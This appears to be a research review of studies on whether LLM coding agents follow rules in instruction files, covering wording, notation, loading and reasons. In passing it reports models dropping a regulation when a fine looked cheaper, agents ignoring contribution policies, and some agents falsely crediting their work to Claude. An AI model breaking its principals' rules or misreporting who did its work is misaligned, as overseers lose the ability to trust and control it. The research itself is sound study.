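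Notation adds length. Compared with plain text, the encyclopedia took 22% more tokens in prose, 26% more in Markdown and 37% more as a table. The Markdown version gave every attribute a bold label, so adding Markdown to an ordinary file of rules probably lengthens it by less.

### JSON, XML and YAML

Eliav left JSON and YAML to future work and did not test XML. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on any of the three, giving several current models the same standing rules in each notation and checking every rule with a program. The closest tests measure something slightly different, and their results conflict.

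The broadest of these studies, *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025), found no difference between formats. Ten models used a checklist of what a systematic review should report to judge whether each of ten published reviews met each item (a systematic review gathers and assesses the existing research on a question). Their average accuracy was 45.2% without the checklist and between 78.7% and 79.7% with it, whether it was in Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text. However, the models were applying criteria to somebody else's text, which is not quite the same as obeying rules about their own behaviour. The average could also hide opposite effects, if some models did better with one format and others with another.

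A security filter was more accurate with its policy in ordinary language (96.8%) than with the same content in JSON (90.7%). In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) built the filter to read what a developer types to a coding agent and stop messages containing passwords, personal data or confidential information. They put the policy in the system prompt of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 927 messages.

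The JSON accuracy figure is hard to square with the paper's other results. Of the 927 messages, 368 were sensitive. The JSON policy stopped 92.7% of those and wrongly blocked 1.3% of the rest, which implies about 96.3% accuracy. The filter could also mark a message for review, and the accuracy figure may count some reviews as errors where the other two rates do not. The real gap between the JSON and ordinary-language policies could therefore be six points or half a point. The JSON policy missed more sensitive messages than the ordinary-language one (about 27 against 13) but raised fewer false alarms (about 7 against 17). Park and colleagues had also refined the policy by testing the ordinary-language version and correcting its mistakes, which may have favoured that version. A one-line instruction with no policy scored 64.6%, so here too the content mattered much more than its notation.

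XML did much worse than prose in the most direct test. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, studied a system that drafts answers to public tenders using an open-weight model. One file in its prompt held the guidance for a particular bid, such as which product to offer and what to emphasise. They converted this file from prose to nested XML and compared 31 answers under each version. A language model judged that 23 answers properly addressed the question with the prose file, compared with 15 with the XML file. The rest partly or mostly restated the request.

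Yu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the XML tags changed which details stood out and that the model wrote about those details. The XML file began with a tag naming the requester, and more than twice as many answers opened with the requester as the subject of the sentence. Yu and colleagues also argue that structure helps a model find things in a document but hurts when the model has to write from it. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one system and one model, and the difference was eight answers. The judge scored the quality of the answers and did not check whether the model had followed each instruction in the file.

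Research on skills is mixed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, broke skills into short instructions and gave the same instructions to a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, either as running text or under headings with labelled fields for kind, priority and operation. Over 40 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded 37.5% of the time with running text and 29.2% with the structured version. The 95% interval runs from 18.3 points worse to 0.8 points better for the structured version, so chance could account for the difference. *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026) argues that prose is the main bottleneck when agents use skill libraries, because a Markdown skill mixes what the skill produces with how to call it, and the agent has to work out both each time. This supports stating the two separately, which an author could also do in prose. Both papers measure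 whether the agent completed its task, which doesn't show whether it obeyed the rules, since it can succeed while breaking a rule or fail while following them all.

YAML has the weakest evidence, because recent tests used it for tasks and facts rather than rules. Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, rewrote 164 coding problems in JSON, Markdown and YAML and gave each version to GPT-4o ten times. Consistent formatting brought only minor gains in the number of correct programs. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, described a database in YAML, Markdown, JSON and a compact notation called TOON, then asked 11 models to write queries for it. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4%, with no significant effect of notation. The three most capable models varied by 5.4 points or less between their best and worst notation, while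 Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, varied by 20.1 points. A database description contains facts to look up, so these results are more comparable to the encyclopedia experiment than to the essay rules.

People sometimes also cite tests of JSON output in this debate. *The Format Tax*, for instance, compares free-form answers with answers that must be in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. An instruction such as "reply in JSON" sets the format of the reply, but the instruction itself can be written in ordinary prose.

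### How much a specification should spell out

Configuration syntax also appeals to people because it encourages them to make everything explicit. Jin (2025), in *FASTRIC*, tested how explicit a specification should be, using a maths tutor for young children. The tutor offers easy or hard problems, asks one question, marks the answer, then asks whether the child wants MORE problems at that level or a CHANGE of level. Jin wrote this procedure at four levels of formality:

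- Level 1 tells the tutor to ask a question and then offer MORE or CHANGE.
- Level 2 adds numbered steps and exact words for marking an answer.
- Level 3 describes easy and hard problems separately, with explicit jumps between them.
- Level 4 adds more instructions to wait, capitalised words such as MUST, and a closing list of critical rules.

Each of three models ran each version 20 times, making 240 runs. The child's lines were scripted, and each conversation had 21 turns in total. The score is the share of those turns completed before the tutor's first mistake, so an early mistake lowers it more than a late one.

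| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 685 billion parameters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5, roughly a trillion by Jin's estimate | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4, 14.7 billion | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Jin concludes that each model has its own best level of formality, which depends on the model's capacity. The table doesn't show a simple relation between that level and size. The smallest model did best with the most explicit version, although its scores varied widely from run to run, while the two large models differed in how well they did with that version. With only three models, from three developers, the effect of size also can't be separated from the other differences between them. For example, ChatGPT-5 always reasoned before replying, and the other two did not.

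The levels differ in content as well as formality. At one point the child replies "yes" when the choice is between MORE and CHANGE, and the tutor should repeat the options, but only level 4 includes this instruction. Level 1 also leaves out the instruction to mark answers, though the score requires it. Part of the improvement from level 1 to level 3 may therefore come from telling the model what the test requires.

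ChatGPT-5's score fell sharply at level 4 because the model sometimes rejected the scripted child's "more", which was typed in lower case. Under the critical rules, any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE" is invalid and the tutor must ask again. Jin counts the rejection as a violation, but the model was arguably following the rule exactly as written. A tutor that fails at that turn scores 6 out of 21, or 0.29, however well it would have done afterwards. Writing more detailed rules gives an author more chances to specify something unintended, and a model that follows instructions closely will act on the mistake. All four versions used Markdown headings and lists, so the experiment offers no evidence about the effect of notation.

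### Turning a pile of instructions into a checklist

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, came closer to testing organisation. They drew between 1 and 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22, such as "output valid JSON", "use at most 50 words" and "avoid the word 'however'". They made 30 stacks at each size and tested each stack on ten requests for advice, using programs to check whether the replies complied. With one instruction, the three models tested all complied about 96% of the time. With 20, compliance fell to 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.1% for GPT-5-mini.

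No model could have followed all 20 instructions. The stacks were drawn at random from a pool in which 15 of the 231 possible pairs contradict each other, and any 20 instructions from it include several of those pairs. For example, a reply can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150. "Output valid JSON" conflicts with nine other instructions. A model that obeys it can fail those nine, while a model that ignores it fails one, so a low score may partly reflect which of the conflicting instructions the model followed.

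As a remedy, Anand and Chattaraj propose an "instruction compiler." Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the stack of instructions once as a numbered checklist with category headings, and the developer reuses that checklist for every request. The rewrite also merges overlapping instructions, adds a note on which instruction takes priority when two conflict, and ends with a reminder to verify every item. Across stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, it raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

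Two control versions help to show what caused the gain. One padded the original list with extra text, and the other sorted it by category without rewriting anything. The results with 20 instructions were:

| Version | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20.4% | 45.3% | 62.7% |
| Rewritten checklist | 32.2% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Original with padding | 21.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
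| Original sorted by category | 21.4% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Sorting related instructions together raised GPT-5-mini's score by one point, compared with nearly twelve for the full rewrite, so grouping alone evidently doesn't explain the gain. But no version added only headings and numbers, which means the experiment can't separate the effect of visual layout from the effects of the merging, the priority notes and the final reminder. The priority notes could easily have accounted for much of the gain, since the list was guaranteed to contain contradictions, and they add information that the original list lacked.

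The benefit was also larger for weaker models within each company's range. In a single run with 20 instructions, the rewrite added 9.0 points for Claude Haiku, 6.0 for GPT-5-nano and 7.0 for Gemini Flash-Lite. The changes for the largest models were −2.0 for Claude Opus, +4.0 for GPT-5.5 and −1.0 for Gemini Pro. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model works out the structure of a messy prompt as it reads, so writing the structure down adds little. They did not compare the rewrite with a prompt that a competent person had organised. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of its instructions.

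### How much formatting can be worth

None of these experiments gives a reason to expect that models in general will follow rules more reliably in Markdown, a table or JSON than in prose. The effects that hold across models come from the prompt's content, specifically whether it includes the criteria at all and how many rules apply together. Notation affects particular models, often smaller or open-weight ones, and a developer can't predict whether it will help or hurt. Qwen 35B, for example, did worse with the Markdown that many guides recommend. The evidence supports organising instructions only for weaker models given a disordered set, and even there the benefit may come from resolving conflicts between the instructions.

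Even a small effect could be useful. If a model had twenty rules and broke each one independently, a notation that raised compliance with each rule from 95% to 96% would raise the chance of following all twenty from 36% to 44%. But it is hard to find out which notation is better for a given model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 96% at the usual significance level, a developer would need about 6,700 independent checks in each notation. Differences between Markdown and YAML over a few dozen sessions will therefore be mostly noise.

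## Does the wording of a rule matter more than its notation?

The experiments on notation put the same sentence in different formats, so they can't show what happens when the sentence changes. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed only the sentence. They took 86 coding tasks from ten open-source repositories that already had instruction files and added one rule as the last line of each file. The rule told the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the opening line of every Python function it added or modified. McMillan had used the same rule to study how people organise such files. The rule suits an experiment because a program can check it and no agent would write the comment unprompted.

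### One rule in four sentences

Two Claude models ran in Claude Code and two open-weight models ran in Qwen Code. Each model attempted every task three times under each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or modified carried the comment, so one omission was enough to fail, as with the all-rules rate. Tsuchida and colleagues excluded sessions in which the agent touched no Python function.

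| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command: add the comment to "every Python function you add or modify" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Command with a reason: the same, "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions" | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Conditional: "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment" | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
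| Prohibition: "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Sonnet 5 followed the direct command four times as often as the prohibition. In Eliav's notation experiment, the same model's compliance with rules written in Markdown and in plain text never differed by more than 1.2 points. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but someone whose agent runs on Sonnet 5 would probably gain much more from rewording a rule than from reformatting it.

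Opus 5 was less sensitive. Its best and worst wordings were 14 points apart, and only the differences between the conditional and the two commands were too large to attribute to chance. Since both Claude models ran in the same harness, the difference between them must come from the models. The much lower rates in Qwen Code are harder to explain, because both the harness and the models changed. Tsuchida and colleagues point out that each harness inserts the file into the prompt differently, but they didn't run a Claude model in Qwen Code or an open-weight model in Claude Code. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never obeyed the rule, so its results can't show which wording is better.

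The conditional did worse than both commands in all three pairs where wording made a significant difference. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional is easier to overlook because the agent must judge whether its own action meets the condition. However, the direct command also applies only to functions that the agent adds or modifies, so under either wording the agent has to notice that it is adding or modifying a function.

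Another difference is that both commands say "every Python function", while the conditional and the prohibition say "a Python function". An agent that marked the first function it edited but forgot the fourth would fail, so "every" may have helped agents follow the commands. A conditional that ended with "add the comment to every one of them" would test this.

The prohibition is a double negative that requires an action, unlike an ordinary ban, which an agent can obey by doing nothing. It is also ambiguous, since "never modify a function without the comment" could mean "leave alone any function that lacks the comment". The agents didn't follow that reading; they edited the functions and left out the comment. If they had followed it, they would have edited no existing functions, and many sessions would have dropped out of the count. But 74 of 1,032 sessions dropped out under the prohibition,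 close to the 72 under the direct command.

Tsuchida and colleagues tested one sentence for each wording, so the results may reflect those particular sentences rather than conditionals or prohibitions in general. They also tested only one rule. Tasks from the same repository share an instruction file and a code base, so the 86 tasks provide weaker evidence than 86 independent tasks would.

### Negatives, length and word order

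Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested several sentences of each kind. They gave models 100 short questions, asked for answers of an exact length, and phrased the length requirement in different ways. The same program counted the words each time. These are the average results for the eleven models in their main analysis, where N stands for a number between 5 and 12:

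| Instruction | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

The double negative worked as well as the plain request, so double negatives don't always confuse a model. The two sentences that begin with "avoid" are 18 points apart, so an author can't predict how well a rule will work from its opening word alone.

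Positive sentences can also produce low compliance. In a further test on nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" achieved 54.9% compliance, but "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" achieved only 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worse "avoid" sentence with the same models. The longer sentence puts the number at the end, much as Tsuchida's conditional puts the required action after the condition. Word order could therefore explain some of the conditional's poor results, although Zhan and colleagues did not test conditional rules.

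The effect also depends on the requirement. When a reply had to contain a given word exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction, and models usually failed by leaving the word out. When the reply had to be valid JSON with particular fields, the "avoid" version did best, with 20.6% compliance, compared with 13.1% for the positive version.

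Proofreading won't reliably catch these problems. Zhan and colleagues consulted five people, who all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" demands exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain request. The tests used single questions with no system prompt, so they are weak evidence about coding agents. The results are still a good reason to test the exact wording of an important rule rather than trust general advice about positive and negative phrasing.

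### What the rule asks for

Wording can help only if the model is able and inclined to follow the rule. Harness-IF provides the broadest evidence on which rules those are. In its main experiment, 12 models attempted 60 coding tasks three times each. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules, and the experiment produced verdicts on 256 different rules. Overall compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and every model did several points worse on against-prior rules.

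To find out what models do by default, Huang and colleagues ran tasks on nine models without the rule. If at least five of the nine behaved the same way, the team treated that behaviour as the default and labelled a rule against-prior if it required something else. The runs established a default for 287 of the 642 rules in their library. Of the verdicts on against-prior rules, 44% use a label from these runs, 47% use a label the team had already assigned by judgement, and the rest use labels of unknown origin.

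This method could have been circular, because some of the 12 models tested had also helped to define the defaults. But the gap was just as clear for the seven models that had not, at 5.6 points on average. In one typical failure, the task naturally invited explanation, and two agents wrote an extra documentation file even though the rules explicitly banned it.

Rules of different kinds were not equally difficult:

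| Kind of rule | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Preference, such as favouring a compact report | 90.6% |
| Conditional requirement, such as validating a configuration file if it changes | 79.7% |
| Upper or lower limit on a quantity | 79.4% |
| Unconditional requirement or ban | 76.0% |

The subject of a rule also mattered. Models followed 82.6% of rules about quantities, 76.0% of rules about workflow, such as "run the tests before every commit", and only 70.9% of rules about the form of their output, such as which language to reply in. They broke rules that required an action slightly more often (23.8%) than rules that banned or capped something (20.8%).

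Conditional rules did slightly better than commands in Huang and colleagues' study, whereas Tsuchida and colleagues found that a conditional did clearly worse. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues compared different requirements, while Tsuchida and colleagues changed the wording and kept the requirement the same. Validating a configuration file after changing it may be easier, or closer to what models already do, than keeping every reply in a particular language. Rewriting the language rule as a conditional wouldn't make it easier to follow.

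The same distinction applies to prohibitions. An agent can break most bans in Harness-IF, such as the one on leaving generated cache files behind, only by acting. An agent breaks Tsuchida's prohibition by omitting a comment, so Huang and colleagues would have to group it with requirements to act. Sonnet 5's 17.3% is therefore not evidence that models ignore bans.

The differences between kinds of rule are also uncertain because a language model helped to decide most of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had a second model rejudge 200 verdicts. Both judges gave a clear answer on 116, and they agreed on 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.163. An earlier comparison between human labels and a slightly different version of the original judge gave a kappa of 0.515. A gap of less than four points between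 conditional rules and commands could easily disappear with another judge. The against-prior gap is more trustworthy because it also appeared for every model in the verdicts that programs reached alone, where it averaged 13.1 points.

Evidence from real projects also suggests that some rules are much harder to follow than others. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in use. They used scripts to check whether each commit complied, and found that agents followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Part of this split arises because the typical instruction applied to only three commits, and about a quarter applied to just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues also couldn't observe the same projects without the rules,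 so some of the instructions that agents always followed may describe what they would have done anyway.

### "Do not" against "do"

Some advice goes further and recommends prohibitions over positive instructions, based on an experiment in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a file of 18 rules and 35 real bugs to fix, then removed one rule at a time. Removing any one of three prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered the share of bugs fixed by more than five points, while removing any one of four positive instructions, such as "follow code style", raised it by more than five points. Removing any of the other 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

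The evidence for this pattern is weak. With 35 bugs, each one is worth 2.9 percentage points, so a change of two bugs was enough to label a rule helpful or harmful. The agent's results also varied between identical runs. When Zhang and colleagues reran 17 tasks that it had seemed to solve reliably, it succeeded only 88.2% of the time. Only the ban on refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself, and that effect would no longer be significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

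Like the studies of skills, the experiment measured whether the agent completed its task, not whether it obeyed. The bans also differed from the positive instructions in content. They mostly kept the agent from making unnecessary changes, which is useful when success means passing a set of tests. A fair test of wording would compare two versions of the same rule, such as "do not refactor unrelated code" and "change only the code that the issue requires".

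Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the presence of rules matters more than their phrasing. The agent fixed 50.0% of 58 bugs without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with each of seven rule files. A random selection of other people's rules did as well as a carefully chosen set. But all seven comparisons used the same single run without rules. In another experiment on the same bugs, three runs without rules averaged 60.3%, so an unusually low score in that single run may account for much of the apparent benefit.

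### Capitals and words like MUST

People often try to make a rule more forceful with capitals or a label such as "IMPORTANT". In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used capitals for the part of a text that contained the answer to a question, and measured attention, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each token. Attention shifted towards the capitals in every language model they tested that didn't reason before answering. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and reasoning weakened the effect. The study mostly tested how small open-weight models find answers, so it doesn't show whether a current agent obeys "NEVER" more often than "never".

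Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, came closer to testing rules. They rewrote business procedures, such as the steps for classifying dangerous goods, using MUST, SHOULD and MAY as a 1997 internet standard defines them. In early trials, adding those words alone made a negligible difference, though they give no figures. Their full rewrite also specified which tool to use at each step, the thresholds for each decision and what to do in unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right answer in 82.6% of cases with the full rewrite, compared with 60.8% with the original procedure.

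Some of that gain came from the model skipping the procedure, because the extra detail let it work out answers without using the tools. If only answers from runs that used at least half of the expected tools count, the rise is from 60.6% to 78.4%. That is still large, and it comes from telling the model more about what to do. There is little sign that the capitalised words contributed.

Changing a rule's verb can affect compliance when it changes the obligation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to recommend a supplier and put an environmental regulation in the system prompt. When the prompt said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten models complied every time. When it only mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, largely stopped complying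 when the verb changed from "expects" to "recommends". But a recommendation is optional, so this was arguably a correct reading of the sentence. An author who wants a rule always followed should avoid softening it for politeness.

### Giving a reason

In Tsuchida's experiment, adding a reason to the rule raised gpt-oss-120b's compliance from 6.7% to 20.4%, made no real difference to Opus 5's, and lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 points. Nobody has explained Sonnet 5's drop. The added length may have caused it, or the reason may have led the model to treat the comment as something that mattered only to the audit system. Tsuchida tested only one reason on one rule, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

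A reason can also give the model grounds for breaking the rule. Okamoto and colleagues added to their prompt that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the extra cost of the cheapest certified supplier. Although the rule was still a command, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Five of the 12 models still complied every time. With a larger fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, and the prompt also told the models to keep costs down, which encouraged them to weigh the fine against the saving.

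Giving a reason for a coding rule can have a similar effect, even without mentioning a penalty. If the rule is "Run the tests before every commit, because the main branch deploys automatically," an agent working on a branch that never deploys could reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't apply there. If the tests should run on every branch, the rule's author could add "on every branch" or choose a reason that holds for all of them.

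## Does it matter how a rule is filed and loaded?

In the experiment on wording, the rule was always the last line of an instruction file that the harness loaded. Teams that maintain such files also have to decide how long the files should be, where to put an important rule and whether to split the text across several files. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested these choices in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, which produced 16,050 new or modified functions.

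The rule required the agent to put a `@tracked` comment on the first line inside each of these functions. Tsuchida and colleagues later used the same comment. The compliance rate is the share of functions that had the comment, so a session with sixteen functions gives sixteen results. In sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had it, so any compliance was a response to the rule. The rule is trivial, though, and results may differ for harder rules.

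### Length, position and number of files

In 1,200 of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a web application template. The reference version had a single 250-line CLAUDE.md with the rule on line 2. McMillan changed one feature at a time, padded the files with realistic material on other subjects, and ran each version ten times on each of five coding tasks.

| What changed | Versions | Compliance rate |
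|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two more CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

The contradicting rule prohibited all comments inside a function body except documentation. For that comparison, the `@tracked` rule was in the middle or at the bottom of CLAUDE.md.

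None of these differences was statistically significant. That can mean that a feature has no effect, or that the experiment was too noisy to reveal one. McMillan used Bayes factors to tell these apart. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data would be under two hypotheses:

BF₁₀ = P(data | the feature has an effect) / P(data | the feature has no effect)

The Bayes factor was 0.096 for file length and 0.053 for the contradicting rule, so the data were about 10 and 19 times more probable if those features have no effect than if they do. These ratios depend on how large an effect one expected beforehand, but they stayed above four under every assumption McMillan tried. The calculation for length tests for a steady rise or fall as the file grows, so it doesn't exclude a small peak at 250 lines.

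The results for position and the number of files have no such support. McMillan only failed to find an effect, and the strength of that evidence depends on the study's power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. In simulations, the power to detect a 10-point difference was 99% for both position and the contradicting rule, 82% for the number of files and 70% for file length.

McMillan overstates the evidence in concluding that the data rule out effects of position or file structure larger than about six points. Compliance was about six points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2, and six points lower with four files than with one. The margin of error was 5.9 points either way, so true drops of nearly 12 points would also fit the data. The power figures make such a large drop unlikely for position, but a drop of four or five points could easily be real.

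The results don't support Anthropic's advice to keep each file under 200 lines. However, the extra lines in McMillan's files covered other subjects. In Eliav's essays, where every rule applied at once, compliance fell steeply as the number of rules grew. McMillan's files were also small compared with the rest of the input. A 250-line file is two or three thousand tokens, and Claude Code adds tens of thousands of characters, so moving a rule from the top of the file to the bottom barely changes its position in the whole input.

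The `@tracked` rule was also always in the project's top-level CLAUDE.md, and McMillan imported AGENTS.md into that file so that Claude Code would load both. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of moving a rule to a file that the harness might not load.

### The task and the point in the session

The coding task affected compliance far more than the arrangement of the files did. The agent marked 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics dashboard and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, although the two tasks had similar numbers of functions. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, but a single pair of tasks can't show that editing caused the lower rate, because these two also differ in their subject and in the kinds of code they require.

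Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. The odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower with each further function, where the odds are the chance that a function has the comment divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an agent has a 70% chance of marking a function, the odds are 2.33. One function later the odds would be 2.20, or a 68.8% chance, and ten functions later the chance would be about 57%.

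That smooth curve averages very different patterns. On the dashboard task, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function. On a task that added a login system, compliance fell early and then recovered, with no overall trend. Compliance also varied by file type. In the dashboard's component files, it fell from 98% over the first three functions to 66% over the next twelve and 14% over the eight after that, while in page and layout files it stayed high throughout.

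McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not set out to test it, so it needs a planned replication. It appeared again with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second, larger codebase. Claude Code loads the file once, at the start, so each new function puts more text between the rule and the work. That may explain the decline, but the data can't show whether it does.

In sessions where the agent left the comment off at least one function, the first such function was typically the fourth it wrote. It still marked 55.0% of functions after that, so it had not abandoned the rule. Altogether, 756 of 1,150 sessions contained an omission, and at most 82 of these were on the two smallest tasks, which usually needed only one function. The agent therefore marked every function in at most 16 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks (2.3%), even though it marked about 62% of the functions across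 all 690. Newer models may do better. Sonnet 5 marked every function in 71.6% of the sessions in which Tsuchida and colleagues gave it a direct command, though on different tasks.

### Rules that never reach the model

An agent can break a project's rule for three reasons: the rule never entered the model's input, it entered but had no effect, or the harness dropped it when summarising a long session. These failures can look identical in the finished code, but rewording a rule can't help if the model never received it.

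Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, measured how often agents look for rules. Many open-source projects now have policies on AI-written contributions, often in a contributing guide or the template for pull requests (proposed code changes). The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and gave four agents 106 real issues to fix in 49 such projects. When the harness didn't load the file containing the relevant rule, the agents opened that file in only 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. They broke the rule in 248 of the 347 runs, including 242 in which they never opened the file.

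Agents sometimes complied without reading the policy. GPT-5.5 ran a project's required checks in 92% of runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 4%. GPT-5.5's figure must mostly reflect its usual behaviour. A rule published where human contributors will look for it can therefore have almost no effect on agents.

Instruction files can also fail to load. Anthropic's documentation describes several ways in which a rule can stay out of Claude Code's input:

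| Loading choice | What happens |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md mentions AGENTS.md in an ordinary sentence instead of importing it | The file stays out of the input unless Claude chooses to open it; the import `@AGENTS.md` loads it automatically |
| The import path is in quotation marks or backticks | Claude Code doesn't import the file |
| A developer adds a personal CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md | By default, Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md for that developer |
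| A rule file has a `paths` field | The rule loads only once Claude reads or edits a matching file |
| Someone edits CLAUDE.md during a session | The change waits until the user runs `/compact`, opens the file through `/memory` or starts a new session |

The `/context` command lists the instruction files that Claude Code has loaded, so a developer can check for most of these problems before rewriting anything.

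Loading a file on demand can work if the agent knows that the file exists. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three arrangements in Claude Code and Codex: no project guidance, guidance that was always in the input, and topic files that the agent could open and was given a hint to consult. One project's guidance warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per session without the guidance, 2.44 times when it was always in the input and 1.67 times with the topic file. So the guidance seems to have worked at least as well when loaded on demand. But Khatri found this only after the main analysis, in a handful of tasks from one project, and it could be due to chance.

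### Rules that arrive and have no effect

Agents generally follow the instructions in a file that has loaded. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied four coding agents on 138 tasks from projects with instruction files written by their developers, and on 300 tasks from projects without them. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used a project's own special tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. Projects that mention a tool are also more likely to need it, which exaggerates the contrast, but agents also used these tools less when the researchers removed the files.

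Following the instructions didn't measurably help the agents finish their tasks. Agents solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks with the developers' files than without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Model-written files slightly lowered the success rate, again within the range of chance, and raised the cost by 20% to 23%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the extra cost partly to obedience, because agents with instruction files ran more tests and searched more of the code.

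Models can fail to comply with contribution policies even after the rule is loaded. In one condition, Yang and colleagues copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md and made sure every harness loaded it. The table shows compliance before and after this change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness; the two GPT models ran in Codex; and Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
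|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 23% → 20% | 17% → 60% | 40% → 76% | 37% → 77% |
| Run the required checks | 54% → 46% | 4% → 8% | 92% → 92% | 42% → 42% |
| Submit no AI-written contributions | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Loading the disclosure rule raised compliance by 36 to 43 points for three agents, so much of the original failure occurred because the rule had never reached the model. Some of the remaining failures were false disclosures, in which GPT-5.3-Codex or DeepSeek credited the work to Claude. Loading made no real difference to whether agents ran the required checks. According to the paper's introduction, quoting the rule raised compliance with the checks too, but the paper's results show a gain only when a message after the run named the rule that the agent had broken. After that message, the agents ran the checks in 58 of the 62 cases where they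 had skipped them.

The ban on AI contributions had almost no effect. The 10% for GPT-5.5 is three refusals in 30 runs, and even zero refusals in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. Unlike the other rules, this one requires the agent not to do what the user asked. An agent that must disclose that it is an AI, for example, can still fix the bug.

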